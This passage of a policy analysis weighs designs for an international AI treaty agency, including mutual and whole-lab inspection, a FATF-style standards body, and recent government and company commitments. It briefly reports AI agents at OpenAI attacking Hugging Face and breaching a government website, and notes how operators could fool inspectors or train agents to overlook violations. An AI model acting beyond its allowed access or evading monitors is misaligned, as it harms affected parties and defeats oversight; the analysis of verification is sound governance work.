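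The teams made different recommendations based on the same data. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral organisation with continuous monitoring, site visits to check anomalies, and challenge inspections triggered automatically by unusual computing activity. They argue that states rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful protector, so verification can't depend on accusations.

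The database records what treaties provided for, but not how well those provisions worked. It counts the OPCW's unused right to challenge inspections the same as the monitoring at Votkinsk, where inspectors stood at the gate every day. The numbers are therefore good evidence that two governments could agree to inspect each other without an agency, but weaker evidence about which arrangement detects more cheating.

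### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents and discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day | News, papers, patents and chip shipments, sorted by country and company | High |
| Voluntary reports from states | Developers publish computing use, incidents and audit results | Medium |
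| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

Independent researchers could build the database now without anyone's permission. Krawec rates the hardware list low because no body has the power to demand it. That is a reason to create such a body and doesn't show that the list would fail. The easiest tools are the least useful against a determined cheat, who won't publish a secret project or voluntarily report it. Krawec suggests an international research programme on verification for the next few years, perhaps under the OECD.

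The comparison is strongest for hardware. AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few specialised plants, and inspectors can count, seal and track them. The IAEA's glossary describes states borrowing nuclear material from another site for the duration of an inspection, or replacing real fuel with dummies, and an operator could use the same tricks with chips.

The nuclear comparison fails for the models that AI chips produce. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium. An AI inspector may also have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, rather than measure a substance as a nuclear inspector does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the procedures for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997, while AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months.

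The politics would also differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's compulsory inspections fall mainly on other countries. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because they do most of the large-scale work. The INF Treaty is the better precedent for that step, because the two strongest powers of the time opened their own sites to each other. But inspectors who read an AI company's code would learn far more than the Americans did at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant.

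### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on a secret project know things that no sensor can detect. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 50 staff then has a 39% chance of exposure in a year, and one with 500 staff has a 99% chance.

Iraq's programme stayed hidden for about a decade, although it had 20,000 employees. If each had independently had even a one-in-10,000 chance of telling the inspectors in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would have been 86%. Such calculations are misleading for a dictatorship, where fear affects everyone at once, so adding staff adds little chance of exposure. A treaty could improve the odds by giving informants a secure way to reach the agency, and asylum for them and their families. An American government would notice that these protections still worked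 better in California than in a military laboratory in China.

What inspectors learn from interviews depends on who chooses the witnesses. Until August 1995, Iraq tended to offer inspectors a spokesman for each technical area. Then Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk and hurriedly handed over large quantities of documents, and inspectors gained access to all the relevant staff. An AI agency would need the right to choose interviewees from a company's payroll, to interview them without their managers or a government official in the room, and to compare their accounts with job logs.

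National intelligence led to the most productive searches in Iraq, including the raid that uncovered the weapons designers' papers. But Baute warns that defectors can embellish or invent stories, and that a government's own analysts may feel pressure to support its policy. He recommends that inspectors check such claims on the ground. Between 1998 and 2002, when no inspectors were in Iraq, pessimistic guesses went unchallenged.

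Inspection is easier when the state wants to prove its compliance. South Africa secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons by 1991, disclosed them in 1993 and invited inspectors to every site involved, according to SIPRI (2023). An AI inspection agency would probably deal mostly with states less open than South Africa but less obstructive than Iraq.

### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja think human inspectors could verify an AI slowdown without waiting for new devices. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading AI companies of both countries. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. They could also walk around laboratories and data centres and question employees. Much of the evidence already exists,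 because many companies record their staff's screens and keystrokes.

This access would let a treaty set rules that chip monitoring can't check. Inspectors could check whether the jobs using the most computing are research into better AI. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, forbid agents to start training runs, and allow further training only in approved fields such as medicine. They could also confirm that a shutdown switch works. In June 2026, inspectors inside OpenAI could have read the alarm about its agents' message board when staff did, three weeks before the company found out about the attack on Hugging Face. They might have misjudged it as staff did, but someone outside the company would have had the chance to object.

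The obvious objection is that companies would lose their trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that companies are losing them anyway, since employees change jobs and publish research, and a foreign state can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is partly true, but stealing secrets piece by piece takes time and may fail, whereas a rival's inspectors would see nearly everything at once. The reply also conflicts with the treaty's own security requirement, because the better companies became at preventing theft, the more they would lose by letting inspectors in. The exchange would also be unequal, since rivals would learn more from the leading company than it would learn from them.

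A narrower version would reduce the loss. Inspectors could be allowed to read sensitive files only in a guarded room, without phones or storage devices, and be barred from opening the weights. Each government could bar its inspectors from working on AI for some years afterwards, though nobody could verify what they told colleagues at home. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies instead, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). An American company would accept such evaluators more readily than it would accept Chinese officials, but China would have less reason to trust their reports.

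The next difficulty is hidden laboratories, which inspectors at known companies can't see. Choussat and Khoja propose auditing chip manufacturers, comparing their sales with the chips in declared use, and searching for any missing chips with satellite images and electricity records. These methods should expose a very large site, but probably not a few hundred chips or those already smuggled into China. Staff at the known companies could provide further evidence, because a hidden project needs experienced researchers and staff would notice if twenty of the best left without an explanation.

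Choussat and Khoja barely discuss whether inspectors would understand what they saw. They suggest that AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, could search the records for violations, but a cheating company could train its own agents to overlook the evidence. Experts would still need to judge what outside agents found. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments might get around this pay gap by lending the agency their own specialists, but these specialists would be the people best able to take secrets back to their own countries.

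Choussat and Khoja say that if either country refused access, the other could still slow its AI development by blocking chip supplies or sabotaging training runs. These measures might delay a rival, but they would do little to encourage any country to admit foreign inspectors. Whole-lab inspection is probably the most powerful method available with present technology, but a government would accept it only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than it feared its rival.

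### A standards body that inspects governments

Trager proposes a standards body that would not send inspectors into companies. He models it on the bodies that set rules for aviation, shipping and, above all, banking. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators meet those standards, and leaves those regulators to supervise the banks.

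The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7 group of rich countries. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a blacklist, and members must examine transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that handles a risky client badly can face fines in the billions and lose its access to dollars, so many banks stop serving such clients.

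An AI version would work through trade. Members would write its standards into their own law, for example by requiring outside safety tests or a way for people to stop any AI that is developing its successor. They could refuse to buy AI services from countries that failed the assessment, and refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking machines. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all supply things that every leading AI developer needs. An earlier paper by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed the same basic system of certifying countries instead of companies.

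The design's main advantage is speed. Ministers could found the body at a summit without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything, and Trager thinks it could be running within months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks. Shlomit Wagman, who helped write and evaluate its standards, argues in Fortune (2026) that the system is far from perfect but changed behaviour on a large scale. More than 120 countries have adopted the FATF's framework for cryptocurrencies.

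It is easier to check whether a country has passed a law than whether its officials enforce it. An assessor reading American statutes in 2026, for example, would have learned nothing about OpenAI's agents. Trager therefore proposes that the body also collect data from the companies that supply computing power and from developers that agree to share information. This would help with careless companies but do little against a government running a secret project, because the body relies on that government's own regulator.

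Trade pressure is also weaker against the strongest members. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times. The FATF can pressure a small country by threatening its access to dollars, but few governments would risk cutting themselves off from American AI, and Washington could retaliate against those that did. Trager expects both powers to join, especially if their trading partners do, but joining would be easier than staying after an unfavourable assessment. Middle powers may have more influence over companies than over the two governments. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), LaForge and Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and audits.

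### Comparing the designs

| Design | Speed | Intrusiveness | Detecting a cheating government | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing agency | Slow; the chemical treaty took four years from signature to entry into force | Moderate | Good at declared sites, weaker elsewhere | High; many states must ratify |
| Mutual inspection | Fast; the INF Treaty took six months | As narrow as the two sides make it | Good between the two, useless for third countries | High, but for only two governments |
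| Whole-lab inspection | Months, if both leaders want it | Extreme | Best inside known companies, weak outside them | Very high |
| Standards body | Months to found, years to change national laws | Low | Poor | Low until it lists a powerful member |

The kind of agency a treaty needs depends on the rule. A standards body can help or embarrass a government that is merely careless about shutdown drills or incident reports, but catching a government that secretly breaks a limit on training requires inspectors with a right of entry.

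Governments could also adopt the designs in sequence. A standards body could start with shutdown laws, security and incident reports while the United States and China tried out mutual inspection at a few data centres. Those trials would produce the procedures and trained staff that an agency needs. Governments might stop at the easiest stage and call the problem solved. They could reduce that risk by agreeing at the outset on a date for the next stage, or on an event that would bring it forward, such as an AI agent that spreads across borders.

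### A minimum design for an agency

The agency's mandate should cover only large groups of AI chips, the most capable models, and the three requirements on shutdown, security and unintended harm. An agency that also dealt with copyright or jobs would face more opposition and need more staff. The agency would have to update its technical rules at least twice a year. If every change needed fresh ratification, the rules would always be out of date, so the treaty should let the council amend them within fixed bounds by a two-thirds vote.

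Inspectors would need access to the whole of any declared site, because Iraq once hid its work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. They would also need continuous monitoring at large data centres, private interviews, and short-notice visits to undeclared sites. The OPCW's voting rule suits these visits better than the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft. The OPCW's council has 41 members, and 31 would have to vote against an inspection to stop it. If inspections were triggered automatically, smaller states would not have to accuse a great power. A trigger should first lead to a request for an explanation, to limit the harm from false alarms.

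If one inspector could follow the work of 25 researchers, the roughly 5,000 research staff at leading companies would require 200 inspectors. Another 100 could visit data centres and chip factories. Paying all 300 an average of $500,000 would cost $150 million a year, and laboratories and equipment might double that. The agency should not copy the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which drives out experienced people. In Iraq, staff turnover twice left the IAEA's team with almost nobody senior who remembered the earlier inspections.

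An inspectorate that depends on governments for money can end up underfunded. The IAEA has complained that funding for its inspections has not kept up with demand. A levy of $15 a year on each of 20 million AI chips would raise the agency's full annual budget of $300 million and add about 0.05% to the price of a $30,000 chip for every year of use. Since most of the chips are in the United States, the US government could still cut off most of the agency's funding by withholding the levy. A reserve equal to a year's budget would give the other members time to replace the money.

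Companies have expertise that the agency needs, but they should not vote on rules that bind them. A proposal from SCSP, an American think tank, would give states two-thirds of the votes and non-state members one-third. If important decisions needed more than two-thirds, the companies could block any of them by voting together. Instead of voting, they could sit on a technical committee and publish their objections. Among states, majority voting can restrain even a great power. In 2023 OPCW members voted Russia off the executive council for the first time, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank.

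The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, fifteen months after inspectors lost access to its main sites. An AI project could be finished in less time. A treaty should therefore fix the steps in advance. A state would have a few days to explain an anomaly and a week to admit inspectors, and 30 days without access would lead to a finding of breach. The agency would report that finding to every party as well as to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against itself. The parties could then suspend chip sales and other agreed benefits without a further vote. The treaty should be equally clear about how those benefits are restored. The OPCW's council adopted a decision to reinstate Syria's rights in July 2026, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to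 Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The prospect of a similar decision would give an offender some reason to cooperate.

Inspectors could abuse their position too, as American spies did in Iraq. Host officials should accompany every team and keep a copy of whatever it records. A state could reject a few named inspectors each year, but not a whole nationality. Anyone who leaked secrets would face prosecution in their home country. A state that repeatedly requested baseless inspections would pay for them and temporarily lose the right to request more.

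The parties would also have to decide what happens to inspections if one of them attacks another's data centres, which the MIRI draft would permit in some circumstances. Iran accused the IAEA of aiding the Israeli and American attacks, which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, denied (The National, 2025). In February 2026 Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). Because of the bombing, inspectors no longer knew where the uranium was. A treaty could require any party planning to use force to give inspectors a chance to visit first. It could also require a sealed copy of the chip register to be kept in a neutral country, so that the count could resume after an attack.

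## Government conduct and opinion polls: is there support for a treaty?

Since 2024, governments have made or backed at least seven international or company commitments on AI. None requires a state to be able to shut down an AI system or to admit foreign inspectors. The table lists them from weakest to strongest legal form.

| Commitment | Legal force | Shutdown, security and unintended harm | Outside checks |
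|---|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi military understanding, November 2026 | Spoken | Humans stay involved in military decisions | None announced |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company pledge | Controls that companies "should" adopt | Audits, on the same terms |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Political appeal | Human control as a principle, safety tests, incident reports | States would "explore" a body that enables verification |
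| Paris Call, November 2026 | Political declaration | Alerts about serious incidents | Outside tests "where appropriate" |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed by both leaders, but not a treaty | Communication about incidents | None announced |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | A general aim of safe and secure civilian AI | None among its functions |
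| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty, in force after five ratifications | Risk management where AI threatens human rights | National oversight and reports to other parties |

### Two treaties with other purposes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties cover part of the requirement on unintended harm. But national defence falls outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to their national security work. For private companies, they can either apply its principles directly or address the risks in some other way. Since private companies develop most large-scale AI, a party could comply without restricting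 the largest training runs.

The convention was still not in force two years later. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, counted none in August, while Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article from late September, reported one, by the European Union. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified.

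A government that signs a treaty is legally bound not to defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify. Signing also earns the government credit at home for supporting human rights and requires very little of it. Ratifying may require a vote in parliament and new domestic law, and it would bring the convention's conference of parties into operation. As Portfolio notes, the conference would monitor how governments carried out the convention and might gradually build common expectations, though it could not punish anyone. If governments hesitate to accept this monitoring, they will presumably hesitate longer to accept inspectors.

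China's project has more members and is looser in content. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by the end of the month. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original 29.

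Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It would match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it, help members build expertise, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. Its purposes include addressing AI risks together, but its listed functions do not include inspection. Members decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so at first two countries could be enough to pass a decision. China was the first to ratify, in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

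Many WAICO members want more AI. At the organization's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to models and computing power and warned that technological restrictions widen the gap between countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). A treaty that limited training runs would have to offer such countries something in return, such as cheap use of existing models.

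### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and perhaps two, and because he did not want to open American AI to a country that was behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

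That position is coherent if the lead is as large and as valuable as Trump thinks. In the game-theoretic models, the leading country is reluctant to sign for the same reason. But the size of the lead is disputed, and Scher and colleagues estimated it at about six months in 2025. Trump's argument is against sharing and slowing down, which not every part of a treaty would require. A duty to rehearse shutdowns or protect model weights would not give China anything, provided the United States could show compliance without revealing how its models work.

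The two governments also agreed on a term that could cause trouble for a treaty. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), both sides will say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Trump dislikes because it makes the intelligence sound fake. Campaigners use "superintelligence" only for future systems, but in the fact sheet's terms, a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on all AI.

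Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The information published in September does not show whether OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website would have qualified if the channel had existed in June.

The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). His announcement after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November was instead about the use of AI by armed forces.

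Bessent described the understanding in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the first, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" would start without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, the attack would satisfy the second rule but break the first.

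No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This is in one respect a step back from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their commitment was narrower, but the White House published it and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

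China's public position puts more stress on control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with all three requirements of a treaty but doesn't commit China to any of them, since a government can endorse human control without letting anyone check whether it exists. China's interest in slowing the leader in AI is a reason to ask Beijing for specifics, such as which data centres it would open to inspection, but not to assume that Xi is insincere.

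Trump told the other Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports both remarks. The two are consistent if Trump would accept a bargain with China but not an international agency. That position would favour mutual inspection over anything run by the UN.

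Even that bargain has become harder to reach. Just before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries, and China threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, partly because Beijing did not know whom in Washington to talk to.

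### Other governments and the UN

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September 2026. They want mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

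This is the closest a group of governments has come to asking for an inspection agency, but they asked only to explore one, and the call has no clause on shutdown or on protecting model weights. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch. The signatories therefore have little large-scale AI of their own to offer for inspection, though they could withhold access to their markets and, in the Dutch case, chipmaking machines.

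Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this call and the WAICO agreement, so the split between the Western and Chinese camps is incomplete. These three countries would be natural hosts for talks that neither the United States nor China wanted to be seen leading.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the idea of such an institution the same day (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). On 23 November he went further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it. The deadline is ambitious, given that in August Magliveras found no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI, and the Council of Europe's much milder convention had by then been awaiting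 ratifications for almost two years.

France sponsored a separate text, the Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November, The Next Web reported. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Including companies alongside governments is useful because companies usually learn of an incident first. But the testing promise commits companies to little if they can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate.

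Some critics consider treaty diplomacy a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says Europe and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and hacking laws, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He has a good point about timing and about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer and the victim were both within reach of American and European law, but his plan would do nothing about a Chinese laboratory or a government's own project.

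Aguirre (2026) wrote *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Aguirre also wants countries to act at once through national licensing, liability and exclusion from their markets but, unlike Spielkamp, welcomes the calls for coordination. Aguirre would add a halt to the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself.

### What the companies have offered

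The heads of the three leading American AI companies each published a plan in June and July 2026. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, compares them:

| Company head | Model | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | US aviation regulator | Compulsory outside tests above a computing threshold, and power to block a release |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Self-regulator of US stockbrokers | An industry-funded body that sees models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first |
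| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | A forum led by Washington that sets standards and makes access to the technology depend on them |

Only Altman's plan is international. His forum would answer mainly to the United States, where OpenAI is based, whereas the nuclear agency it is compared to answers to a board of many states. Görgen, an adviser in a Brazilian ministry, objects that the companies are designing their own regulators and that institutions built in Washington will serve Washington's allies. A country outside the forum would have to accept standards it didn't help write or lose access to the best models. This appeals to Washington because it gives other countries a reason to comply.

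Companies and employees also asked in July for tools to pace AI development. The request doesn't commit them to slowing down, but it is what one would expect from developers in a stag hunt. In September, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made a related case to the UN Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

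Companies have signed a weaker commitment in the United States. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House accord in September. A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States criticized it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When that committee requires a commitment from a company, the law requires the agreement to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord, by contrast, states a belief that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

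The accord is still a starting point. Six competitors have publicly accepted that audits are reasonable, which makes it awkward for any of them to tell Congress that audits are impossible. Making the accord binding by changing "should" to "shall" would take a law or a contract, and some signatories would probably withdraw.

### What polls measure

In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Random error is unlikely to matter much. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin around 64% would be

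$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{1000}} \approx 3\ \text{percentage points}$$

and a majority would remain even if the error were several times larger.

The harder problem is knowing why people answered as they did. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about layoffs, homework, electricity bills or the end of the world. Only the last worry, and perhaps concern about the summer's incidents, suggests support for a treaty on large-scale AI. A voter worried about layoffs might reasonably prefer a tax or a retraining scheme to a treaty that allows Chinese inspectors into California.

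Polls are a better guide when they describe a policy and its drawbacks before asking for an opinion. In early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave American voters a briefing and arguments for and against several AI policies. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats backed an international agency with power to inspect large AI projects. This is evidence that most voters don't reject the idea after hearing the case against it. But the survey came before AI agents were in wide use, and respondents didn't have to give up anything they valued in exchange for the agency.

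Support for a policy tends to shrink when respondents are told what they would have to give up. In November 2018 the same two organisations that ran the October AI poll asked Americans about paying more for electricity to combat climate change. About 57% would accept an extra dollar a month, but 68% opposed an extra ten dollars, even though most respondents believed that the climate was changing. Pollsters might ask an equivalent question about AI, such as whether respondents would give up access to next year's models for five years, or would support an agreement that let Chinese officials inspect American data centres in return for American inspections in China. A treaty's supporters should see the answers before they rely on the 64%.

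Chinese opinion appears to be much more favourable to AI than American opinion. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and respondents may be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. People who like AI may also still support a treaty. But the figures suggest that pressure for a treaty in China would come from officials and scientists before it came from the public.

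In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, however much public support it has. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but a party normally holds far fewer than the 67 seats it would need to approve a treaty alone. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it.

### How a crisis changed positions in 1963

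Governments' stated positions are a poor guide to what they would do after a disaster, though a fair one to what they will do next month. The Soviet Union, for example, changed its position on a nuclear test ban within a year. In August 1962 it refused an offer from the United States and Britain to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October the two superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. By June 1963 they had agreed on a direct communications line, and in August they signed a treaty with essentially the limits that the Soviet Union had rejected.

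Besides the crisis, the Soviet Union's quarrel with China and years of public alarm over radioactive fallout contributed to the treaty. American opinion moved after the leaders did. Roughly half of Americans fully supported the treaty in July 1963, and about 80% did in September, after President Kennedy had campaigned for it. A poll taken that spring would have underestimated the support a president could win.

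Fear of war did not settle the dispute over on-site inspections, however, and the superpowers kept testing underground for decades. Diplomats did not finish negotiating a treaty to ban all tests, with inspections, until 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, although about four in five Americans supported it in polls, and it has never taken effect.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A worse incident might quickly lead the two governments to agree on firm rules for using the channel, or to promise to rehearse shutdowns. It could also lead each government to blame the other and speed up its AI development. Inspection would probably still be the last thing they agreed on, unless inspectors had already tried out the procedures at a few data centres and both sides knew what the visits would reveal.
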